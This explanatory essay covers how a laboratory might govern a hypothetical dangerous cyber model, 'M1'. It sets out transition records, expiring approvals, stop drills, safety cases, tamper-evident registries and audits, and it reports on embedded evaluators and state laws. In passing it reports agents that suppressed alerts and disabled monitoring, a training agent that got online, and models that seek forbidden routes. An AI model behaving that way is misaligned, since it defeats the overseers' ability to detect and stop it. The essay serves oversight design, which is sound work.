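A pause is obviously costly, but nobody can point to an attack it prevented. OpenAI said its stronger security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also described his company's delays as costly. Anthropic had raised $81 billion by going public, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, only 11 days before it announced the November pause. Its market value had briefly reached $2 trillion before settling at around $1.3 trillion.

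These companies did slow down, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent a delay. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But delaying a new model, or holding one back as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, is easier than withdrawing a product that customers use every day. M1's customers may have dismissed a contractor because they had M1, or planned a software release around it.

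Some of this pressure depends on the contract. If the laboratory promises that M1 will be available 99.9% of the time, it can be off for only about two hours in 13 weeks before the laboratory owes its customers money. The contract should exclude safety stops from that promise and require the laboratory to refund unused time. The laboratory can also keep an older model ready, so that a stop slows customers' work without ending it.

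Rivals are a harder problem, because a laboratory that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful one. Amodei considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In September 2026, OpenAI called for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Under shared rules, stopping would put each company at less of a disadvantage. M1's laboratory can't wait for those rules, but a stop of a few days is unlikely to decide who leads the industry.

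Expiry dates help because M1 becomes unavailable by default, so somebody has to argue for keeping it rather than for taking it away. Suppose that a busy laboratory misses one quarterly review in five. It then has a 59% chance of missing at least one in a year. If approvals have no end date, customers will keep using M1 on the strength of old evidence after a missed review, whereas if approvals expire, customers will lose access and their complaints will lead the laboratory to hold the review.

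Renewal could become a formality. The team that wants to renew M1's approval should apply two weeks before it expires and report what happened during the previous 11 weeks. The person with the veto should refuse an application that only repeats the last one. If approval ended abruptly, customers could also be left with half-finished repairs, so in the final two weeks M1 should check repairs but start no new searches unless the laboratory has already renewed its approval. If the approval for outside use expires, M1 returns to local-only, provided its approval for staff use is still valid.

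### Restarting M1

Suppose M1 copied a customer's password to a place where it didn't belong, and the laboratory stopped all use of M1. If this happens once in 20,000 ordinary tasks, researchers would need about 60,000 tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a repair had made the problem any rarer. Finding the conditions that cause the failure takes much less testing. If M1 copies the password in 30 of 100 runs under those conditions before the repair, and in none of 300 after it, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after the repair is about 1% under those conditions. The repair has clearly helped there, but M1 still needs testing under other conditions.

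If researchers can't find the cause, M1 should stay off or return with so few permissions that the same failure would do no harm. In this example, it could read code but not access passwords. The numbers in the checklist are assumed. Everyone named in the right-hand column must confirm their part before M1 goes back to customers.

| Condition for restarting | What the laboratory should have | Who confirms it |
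|---|---|---|
| It understands the cause | An explanation that fits the logs, and a way to reproduce the failure in a sealed environment | The lead researcher |
| The repair works | No failures in 300 runs under the original conditions, and none in 300 runs of new scenarios | Reviewers who did not work on the repair |
| It has looked for other cases | A search of all the stored logs for the same behaviour, including attempts that failed | The head of security |
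| Old access has ended | New credentials for M1 and its users, and a test showing that the old ones no longer work | The head of security |
| M1's earlier work is sound | A check of everything M1 changed since the first sign of the fault | The engineers responsible for each program |
| Affected people know | A message to every affected user and outsider, with a named person to contact | The person in charge of the outside programme |
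| The stop works | A live test, at night, in which the person on duty stops M1 within 60 seconds without asking anyone | A reviewer who watches the test |
| The restart is small | Two of the 12 organisations for the first two weeks, with at most 800 tasks in total | The person with the veto |
| The new approval will expire | An end date no later than the original one, and a written list of what would stop M1 again | The person with the veto |

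## Recording each transition

For every move, the laboratory writes a *transition record* that states what it moved, on what evidence, by whose decision, under what conditions and until when. An investigator may need to find out a year later who let staff use M1 and why. By then, the people who approved M1's restart will have forgotten the details, and some of them will have left.

The law may not require a record for a move inside the company. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models regulated in California and the EU. Its processes apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally, but to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. M1's move to local-only could easily fall outside a policy like that.

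### Permitted moves

| Present state | Next state forward | Moves back, at any time | Only as a signed exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-only | Review-only | None, as this is the strictest state | Local-only, bounded deployment or general release |
| Review-only | Local-only | Research-only | Bounded deployment or general release |
| Local-only | Bounded deployment | Review-only or research-only | General release |
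| Bounded deployment | General release | Local-only, review-only or research-only | None |
| General release | None | Any stricter state, though copies of published weights stay in use | None |

The laboratory can also stop all use of M1, or retire a configuration, from any state.

A forward move takes effect only after the decision-maker has signed the record. When M1 moves back, the person on duty restricts it first and writes the record within a day, so that paperwork doesn't delay stopping an attack by M1.

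Exceptions are for emergencies, such as an intruder inside the laboratory's network while M1 is still in research-only. The security team might need M1 that night, before any reviewer has seen it. The record would include the state M1 skipped, the tests nobody has run, and why waiting would be worse. The exception would expire after 72 hours, and M1 would return to research-only. A customer's deadline wouldn't justify an exception. If three of the laboratory's last ten forward moves were exceptions, its directors should ask what has gone wrong with the ordinary process.

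### The record for M1's move to local-only

The record below covers the first stage of M1's internal rollout, in which ten security engineers use M1 on copies of the company's code. All names, dates and numbers are fictional.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Finding unknown software flaws and writing working attack code for some of them; High in cybersecurity under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
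| Model version and safeguards | M1 checkpoint 14, fingerprint 9c41e07b; refusal training; classifier version 3, strict setting; monitor version 5; one tool, which reads code; at most 10 copies at once |
| Old and new state | From review-only to local-only |
| Limits | Ten engineers on the attached list; copies of company code, except the software that monitors or confines M1; suggestions only; no passwords or network; no task longer than 8 hours; use only while a responder is on duty |
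| Evidence | Capabilities Report, version 4, December 4, 2026: M1 exploited 20 of 50 test flaws. Containment test, version 1, December 14: attackers found no way out of the workspace. Review report, version 2, December 18: no serious unrequested action in 3,200 runs, so a 95% upper limit of 0.094%, against a maximum of 0.1% that the laboratory set on November 9. Monitor test, version 3, December 21: the monitor caught 90 of 100 planted actions. Repair test, version 1, December 21: engineers spotted 46 of 50 flaws hidden in suggested repairs |
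| Failed tests | Stop drill, December 22: M1 took 140 seconds to stop, against a limit of 60. After a repair, it stopped in 41 seconds on January 5 |
| Missing tests | No run lasted longer than 8 hours; no test used a program as large as the laboratory's main one |
| Dissent | K. Lund, reviewer, wanted 500 runs on larger programs first, because models tend to look for forbidden routes when a search is hard. H. Brandt replied that M1 has no network to misuse at this stage, and made the runs a condition of the next one |
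| Decision-maker | H. Brandt, who can refuse any use of M1; signed January 8, 2027, at 15:20 |
| Conditions | Finish the 500 runs by January 22 (K. Lund; deputy, R. Voss). Send the classifier ten forbidden requests every morning (S. Petrie; deputy, D. Moyle). Check that every login has stopped working at expiry (D. Moyle; deputy, S. Petrie) |
| Start and expiry | From January 11 at 09:00 to January 29 at 18:00, or until M1 has done 2,000 tasks, if that is sooner |
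| Stop contact | The security duty phone, day and night. The person on duty may stop M1 alone, and must do so if M1 attempts a serious unauthorised action or if nobody clears a serious alert within 30 minutes |

The stop drill stays under "failed tests" even though M1 passed the second time. A reader may want to know that the switch was too slow less than three weeks before staff began using M1, and may wonder what else the repair changed. Listing the missing tests is also useful, because the laboratory can turn some of them into limits. For example, nobody has watched M1 work for longer than eight hours, so no engineer may leave it running for longer than that.

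People are more likely to leave the entry on dissent blank than any other. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists dissents, in the form of "pre-mortems", among the items in OpenAI's September guidelines. In a pre-mortem, people imagine before a decision that it has gone badly, and write down how. A blank entry could mean that everyone agreed or that nobody dared to object, so each of M1's reviewers should sign either an objection or a statement that they have none.

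For each document, the evidence entry gives the version, the date and only the main result. For a larger decision, the laboratory could cite a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, like those described in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If the record itself grew to 40 pages, staff would probably start copying from the previous record.

### The safety case behind the record

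The laboratory attaches a safety case to M1's record to explain why the move is acceptable, since the results alone don't. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to deployment in a given context, so a safety case for M1's use by ten engineers wouldn't cover a hundred. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts applying a system to certain real-world tasks as deployment, so a safety case can cover the ten engineers' use even though M1 has no customers yet.

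*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI's proposal of September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, any of the senior managers who approve a run could veto it. The managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to read the safety case, but it could also give them a reason to play down an incident.

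OpenAI wrote these guidelines for training, so M1's laboratory has to adapt them. The laboratory's overall claim is that the ten engineers can use M1 under the limits in the record without serious harm to the company or anyone else, and it supports this with four smaller claims.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 rarely takes a serious action that nobody requested | Reviewers gave M1 work like the engineers', and it took no such action | 3,200 clean runs on checkpoint 14 | The engineers' tasks resemble the tests |
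| If M1 does take such an action, it can't reach a live system | M1 has no passwords and no network connection | The containment test of December 14 | Nobody connects the workspace to anything else |
| A harmful repair is unlikely to get into the company's code | An engineer reads every suggestion and applies it by hand | Engineers spotted 46 of 50 hidden flaws | Engineers read as carefully in the third week as they did in the test |
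| The laboratory can stop M1 quickly | One person can cut it off without asking anyone | The 41-second stop on January 5 | The person on duty notices the problem |

Each claim is narrow enough to disprove. The same is true of the claims, quoted by thezvi, that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI. For example, a single attempt at subversion would refute the claim about internal use. No test could settle a claim like "M1 is safe for internal use", because people would argue about what "safe" meant.

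Once use begins, the laboratory should check whether the assumptions still hold. If the engineers start giving M1 much harder programs than the reviewers did, the 3,200 clean runs will provide little evidence of how it will behave, even though nobody has changed M1.

A hidden assumption can also do a lot of damage. Engineers missed 8% of the flaws hidden in repairs. Suppose the laboratory adds an older model that checks each repair and misses 10%. As with M1's refusals and its classifier, the two checks may not fail independently, because the engineer and the older model may both be relying on M1's own explanation of the repair. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a preprint that proposes release controls for dangerous models, gives a formula for this situation. If γ is the chance of a shared failure, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the chances that each check misses when there is no shared failure, the chance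 that both miss is at most

γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂.

With γ at 5%, the limit for M1 is 5.8%, about seven times the 0.8% for independent checks. Adding a third or fourth check can't bring the limit below 5%, so the laboratory would do better to hide M1's explanation from one of the checkers. It should also put its estimate of γ in the safety case, where a critic can challenge it.

A safety case can cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. thezvi worries about enumerating risks in this way, and doubts that even the full set of OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI's experience with the long-task model it paused in July 2026 supports this worry, because the company had to build new tests from failures that its old ones hadn't covered. M1's safety case therefore relies heavily on M1 having no network connection, which protects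 outsiders however M1 behaves.

thezvi also wants developers to count an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. M1's record follows that rule in its stop contact entry. A blocked attempt does no harm, but it is strong evidence against the claim that M1 rarely tries.

### Issuing permissions from the record

A signed record makes no practical difference if anyone with an old password can still run M1. The laboratory can solve this with a *registry*, a database of approved records that the login system has to consult. When an engineer asks to use M1, the system goes through these steps:

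1. It computes a fingerprint of M1's weights, instructions, tools and safeguard settings, and compares it with the one in the record. A fingerprint, or *hash*, is a short string calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the string.
2. It verifies the decision-maker's signature and looks for any later record that restricts M1.
3. It checks the engineer's name, the date and the number of tasks M1 has already done.
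4. It issues a login that lasts for an hour at most, and never beyond the record's expiry.

There is no separate list to which an administrator could add an eleventh engineer. If the registry breaks down, nobody can use M1. The emergency stop should run on separate equipment so that it still works during a breakdown.

Several preprints from 2026 propose parts of such a system. In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, Kang and Wang (2026) built a registry on Amazon's cloud for six AI agents that answer questions about personnel and employment rules. An agent moves from draft to approved to published, and later to deprecated and retired. To leave draft, it needs scores of at least 0.90 for correctness and for choosing the right tools, among other criteria. A person must also approve publication. Other agents search the registry for published agents to help them, so they don't send work to an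 agent that hasn't qualified.

In the demonstration, one agent, based on Amazon's Nova Pro model, scored 0.80 for correctness, below the required 0.90, but the results table marks it as having passed. The only explanation is a note that Nova Pro met the minimum criteria with the lowest margins. The agent was approved but not published, because of a different score, 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations. A numerical criterion is useful only if software checks the score against it and blocks the transition when the score is too low.

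The samples were also tiny, with only five prompts per agent in the first evaluation. Five perfect answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to 45%. Kang and Wang describe the work as a test of the architecture and call for larger datasets in practice. M1's laboratory should adopt the idea of automatic criteria but write them as upper limits on the failure rate, so that a small sample can't pass.

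*SAGE* has a stricter rule. Eslamimehr proposes a signed "release manifest", similar to a transition record, for each version of a system. The version may run only if

valid signature **and** *t* < *t*ₑₓₚ **and** no blocking findings **and** all five readiness checks pass **and** *q* ≤ *β* for every type of risk.

Here *t* is the current time, *t*ₑₓₚ the expiry, *q* the measured risk and *β* the maximum risk the manifest allows. The readiness checks cover access, monitoring, rollback, security and approval. For M1's unrequested actions, *q* would be 0.094% and *β* 0.1%. Every condition must hold, so a good result on one can't make up for a failure on another. Even if M1 had performed perfectly in a million runs, the slow stop drill in December would have kept it in review-only.

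### Records that nobody edits

*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) proposes applying configuration management to AI agents. Software engineers have long used this discipline to identify each version of a program, control changes to it and audit the result. Under ACM, revisions are immutable, so any change to an agent's instructions or tools creates a new revision.

M1's laboratory should apply this rule strictly to its records. M1 can move back and forth between states, but each move gets a new record and nobody reopens an old one. Applying the rule strictly to states as well could mean that a revision never returns to an earlier state. That would be pointless after a false alarm, when nothing about M1 has changed and staff only need to switch it back on. If the laboratory withdrew M1 and repaired it, however, the repaired version would be a new revision and should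 start again from research-only.

ACM also tracks which parts of a system depend on which others. If classifier version 3 turned out to have a flaw, M1's registry could list every record that relied on that version. According to IT之家, OpenAI's guidelines similarly say that developers should be able to find everything a misaligned model was used for, such as producing training data or grading other models, so that they can remove its effects. For M1, each repair could carry the number of the record under which M1 suggested it.

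The registry also needs a tamper-evident log of every record, login and refusal. A common method is a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody alters entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. An insider could recalculate entry 41 and everything after it, so the laboratory should send the newest fingerprint to somebody outside the company every night. The outsider can then detect any later changes to that day's entries.

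OpenAI suggests write-once accounts for the tamper-proof storage in its guidelines, and The Indian Express says these could also prevent accidental edits. It costs little to use both write-once storage, which stops people from changing a log, and a hash chain, which reveals changes if people find a way to make them.

*SAGE* includes a proof that nobody can secretly attach a different policy to a signed log entry without forging a signature or finding two files with the same fingerprint. The proof assumes that no one person controls all the keys. Eslamimehr also points out that a matching fingerprint doesn't make the contents true. If a reviewer did 320 runs and wrote down 3,200, the chain would preserve the false number. A log can also have missing entries, so M1's login system should let nobody in until the log has stored the entry.

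### Checking the rules themselves

A laboratory can also test whether its rules have gaps. Eslamimehr described *SAGE*'s rules as two small models and checked them with PRISM, a program that examines every path through such a model. The model of the release process has eight states and 11 transitions. Eslamimehr used PRISM to confirm that a system in the model is active only if it meets all the requirements, that containment or rollback directly follows every breach, and that the system becomes inactive when its manifest expires or changes.

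M1's table of moves is simple enough to check in the same way. Checking it might reveal, for example, that M1 could move to local-only under an emergency exception and from there to bounded deployment, reaching customers without any review.

The proofs apply only to the formal models. Eslamimehr says they don't show that detectors are accurate, that the infrastructure works or that operators respond, and they don't show how likely a breach is. The services for signing and rollback are specifications that nobody has tested in a running product. A formal model can also make a response look faster than it is. In *SAGE*, containment comes one step after a breach, but it took more than two and a half hours when OpenAI's training agent got online in September 2026.

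### Common faults

One of the easiest serious faults to miss in a record is evidence from another checkpoint. For example, reviewers test checkpoint 14, researchers train M1 for two more days, and the engineers receive checkpoint 15. Both checkpoints are called M1, so the record looks complete until someone compares the fingerprints. Names easily become inconsistent. In Kang and Wang's paper, the sample record lists an agent's model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the list of agents gives it as Sonnet 4. This may only be shorthand, but an outside reader can't tell which model produced the scores.

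Another fault is approval after use has begun. For example, an engineer might get early access as a favour, find M1 helpful, and have someone complete the paperwork the following week. A reader can detect this by comparing the time of the signature with the first login in the log. If engineers do start early, the laboratory should stop them, write the record with the true times and treat the early use as an incident. The record must also keep the evidence as it stood when the decision-maker signed. Kang and Wang's sample record shows an agent published on May 5 with its latest scores from May 8. They say the registry keeps the full history, but a reader with only that record couldn't tell which scores had justified publication.

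Each condition should be assigned to a named person rather than a team, because companies reorganise teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI's preparedness team was the third safety group it had taken apart, after those for superalignment and AGI readiness. The company's head of safety had left in July. If a record had made "the preparedness team" responsible for improving a monitor, it might have been unclear afterwards who should do it. Each of M1's conditions has a named person and a deputy responsible for it. The registry can suspend M1 if a condition is overdue or if both people responsible for it have left.

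Permissions can also remain active after the approval ends. The ten engineers' logins stop on January 29, but one of them may have written a script in the first week that uses a separate password. Suppose each engineer has created three such passwords, and whoever cleans up has a 5% chance of missing each one. With 30 passwords, there is a 79% chance that at least one still works. The registry should therefore issue every password that M1 or its users need, including those for scripts, and set each one to expire with the record. D. Moyle can then try all of them that evening and add the results to the log.

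## Auditing the transitions

Auditors can confirm from M1's registry that the ten engineers' logins stopped working on time, but the registry can't show whether H. Brandt was right to let them use M1, or whether the laboratory's limit on failures was strict enough. Auditors should judge whether staff followed the rules separately from whether the rules and decisions were sound, because staff can follow a bad rule perfectly, or break a good one and happen to cause no harm.

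| Question | For M1's move to local-only | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff follow the rule? | Did Brandt sign before the first login, and did only the ten named engineers use M1? | Internal auditors, with outsiders repeating some of their checks |
| Did the evidence support the decision? | Did reviewers really complete 3,200 runs of checkpoint 14 without a serious action? | Technical experts who took no part in the review |
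| Is the rule good enough? | Should the limit on serious actions have been stricter than 0.1%? | Mainly outsiders, who would suffer much of the harm |

The team that runs M1 should check its own records every week, since it will notice an overdue task sooner than anyone else. But its members want the project to continue, so somebody else has to audit them. Internal auditors are employees who report to the board, which should choose their head, set that person's pay and approve any dismissal. Few AI companies promise anything like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies, and seven got 0% for internal audit.

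The board also has to act on what it hears. Zico Kolter, a member of the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, is quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit control. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that nobody had pushed back. This is encouraging, but the campaign says it doesn't know when or why the committee made the requests.

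Outsiders can be more independent, depending on who pays them. METR takes donations and refuses payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A company could withdraw both after a harsh report. M1's laboratory should hire outside auditors on contracts of at least two years, let them choose their own samples and interviewees, and bar them from selling it anything else during the contract.

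### An audit of M1

Suppose that after a year M1 has 14 transition records and the laboratory has granted people access to it 3,000 times. Four internal auditors spend three weeks on these steps:

1. They read all 14 records. For each one they compare the time of the signature with the first login, and the fingerprint of the tested version with that of the version people used. They also check that somebody completed every condition on time.
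2. They pick one decision by lot and reconstruct it from the raw evidence.
3. They ask the machines, rather than the registry, which people and programs can run M1, and compare the answer with the state that M1 is supposed to be in.
4. They stage a realistic alert at an hour of their choosing and time everything from the alert to M1's last command.
5. They interview everyone who dissented, and some of the people who signed to say that they had no objection.

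Suppose the auditors randomly select the move to local-only. The record lists 3,200 clean runs. By the zero-failure formula that the reviewers used, Brandt needed at least 2,995 to keep the upper limit at or below 0.1%. The auditors could discard up to 205 runs, perhaps because M1 crashed before doing anything, and the decision would still be justified. But if they found one serious action that the reviewers had missed, the upper limit would rise to about 0.15%, and M1 should have stayed in review-only.

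Reading a random tenth of the runs would give the auditors only a 10% chance of finding that one action. They should search all the runs with a different monitor and read whatever it flags. They will probably need AI for this, and its output may be unreliable. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". M1's auditors can test their tools by hiding a few known bad actions in the logs and counting how many the tools find.

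A log with few or no alerts doesn't prove good behaviour either. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI had found that agents in internal use could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The auditors should check that M1's monitor was running all year and that S. Petrie's daily forbidden requests reached the classifier.

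The stop drill starts with the alert because the switch may be the fastest part of a stop. M1's laboratory has already measured 41 seconds from order to stop. In September 2026, most of OpenAI's delay came before anyone gave an order.

In the interviews, the auditors would ask K. Lund whether the record describes the objection fairly, whether the 500 extra runs took place, and whether objecting damaged Lund's career. They should also talk to people who have left. Mikita Balesni was one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, according to thezvi. He described watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why they had to negotiate for something OpenAI's chief executive had already promised. He said nobody had a good answer. A fired employee may hold a grudge, but can also describe conversations like this one, which the auditors would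 be unlikely to find in any record.

### Sampling access grants

Software can compare all 3,000 grants with the registry in seconds. But a person has to investigate whether an engineer really needed M1, or whether the manager who vouched for a customer had ever spoken to them, and can't do that for every grant.

If the auditors examine 59 grants at random and find nothing wrong, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the grants are bad, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. To say with the same confidence that fewer than 1% are bad, they need 299 clean grants. Even then, nearly 30 of the 3,000 grants could be bad.

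One bad grant among the 59 raises the upper limit to about 8%. Auditors should fix the sample size before they look, rather than carry on sampling until the result improves. A sample of 93 with one bad grant supports a rate below 5% only if the auditors had planned to examine 93. If they start with 59 and extend to 93 whenever they find exactly one bad grant, a laboratory with 5% bad grants has about a 7.5% chance of passing.

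The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every bad grant they review. If they miss one in five, 299 clean results support a limit of 1.25%.

A sample can easily miss a single deliberate act. If one employee has let a friend use M1, a sample of 299 grants has about a 10% chance of including that one. The auditors can raise that chance by examining every grant in the riskiest groups, such as emergency exceptions and approvals that managers gave to themselves. Access through a stolen password won't appear on the list of grants, so they should also pick some sessions from M1's usage logs and trace each one back to a grant. The auditors also reconstruct a decision, because a grant can match its record even if the record rests on bad evidence.

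### METR's reviews at Anthropic

Outside reviewers have mostly checked whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "confirmation" and distinguishes it from running new tests with independent methods.

In May 2026, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what Anthropic supplied: five passages left out of the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to flag wherever its conclusions depended on private evidence, so readers know what they are taking on trust. It published both the original review and the updated one, which anticipated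 changes to Anthropic's report, with a list of the differences.

thezvi sums up another METR review as questioning a risk report's methods while affirming that the risk was low. M1's auditors should also report on the method and the conclusion separately, because a poor method that gave the right answer this time may give the wrong one for the next model.

Reviewers and companies don't have to agree before they publish. An internal team and METR each reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic said that it didn't endorse every concern they raised and that more discussion might have settled some of the disagreements, but it published the report and both reviews without waiting.

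Redactions are harder to handle. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR saw the full text and judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons given, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. M1's laboratory could use the same statement, provided the auditors decide whether it is true.

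In November, after an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, making the risks worse. These are fair reasons to keep the details from the public, but not from a regulator.

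The same study shows how outsiders can check whether a company has applied its own rule. After reading METR's report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stood.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months and can follow up a suspicion without negotiating for each document. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

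| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Six people; Anthropic may redact customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and periods only |
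| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of monitors still awaits agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

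Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training encourages and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Each will list the questions that Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI can't suppress a finding for being unfavourable, but it can have confidential information removed, including confidential evidence for a finding. Readers might then learn that a monitor has a serious weakness without seeing Apollo's evidence for it.

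OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo itself if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates security risks or would reveal intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* explains that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Almost anything about how a company trains a model could count as intellectual property, so how much Apollo learns depends heavily on how often OpenAI uses that exception.

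thezvi thinks the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access, partly because the evaluators can't read Slack and don't choose whom they talk to. He also notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation and gives each evaluator different terms. OpenAI answers that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that nobody has yet standardised embedded assessments. thezvi still thinks the arrangement is good if it leads to broader access later.

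The most serious gap in auditing transitions is that nobody is assigned to check OpenAI's own practices. If OpenAI let staff use a model before approving it, Apollo might find out, but only by accident. A second Transluce study, planned for early 2027, would come closer to such a check, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results inform decisions to release a model.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR covers safety practices, but it is very small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. He is right that six people can't read everything, but they could read every record of a move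 between states if the company kept such records, which for M1 would be 14 documents.

### Scoring the rules

An audit can find that everyone followed the rules without showing that the rules are good. Stelling and colleagues tried to measure the quality of the rules by comparing the twelve companies' policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

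Those low marks measure companies against industries that have managed risk for decades. A fairer comparison may be with a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion, which would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the policy | Best practice among peers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
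| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who decides, who checks and who reports to the board. A company could close much of it by adopting practices its competitors already use. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, so an auditor couldn't find that they had broken a commitment by not taking those steps.

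The scores measure what companies have written down, and their practice may be better or worse. When SaferAI, which ran the study, published an earlier round of scores, Google DeepMind complained that they left out some of its safety work, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The scoring also involves judgement. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers much more than written policies, also put Anthropic first overall but rated OpenAI best at risk assessment. It gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. A difference of a few points between companies other than Anthropic probably means little.

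### What the law requires

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from a Washington think tank, compares several of the laws that apply to these policies.

| Law or code | What the developer must do | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework that also covers internal deployment; report serious incidents | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one |
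| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety protocol; report incidents within 72 hours | Optional, with the same disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties to those in California and New York | Compulsory from January 1, 2028, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Give the EU's AI Office a framework; report on each covered model and keep the report current | The AI Act itself doesn't require outside evaluation |

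The duties CSIS lists don't include recording each move inside a laboratory. SB 53 comes closest, because it requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is less than OpenAI spent searching the Linux kernel for flaws. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to commit to less.

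OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how one company meets the Californian and European rules. For each covered model, OpenAI writes a report and documents why it considers the risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. These conditions resemble the assumptions in M1's safety case. If something seriously undermines the reasoning for a model covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI reassesses the risks and updates the report as appropriate. Otherwise, it decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though customers may still be using the old one.

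Illinois will require compliance audits, which mostly check whether staff followed the rule. Developers will also have to publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) lists independent audits among OpenAI's essential elements of safety law, though he wants federal experts to handle highly technical reviews. An Illinois auditor could find that a developer had complied with a framework that barely covers internal use. M1's laboratory should therefore give its auditor the transition records as well, whether or not the law requires it.

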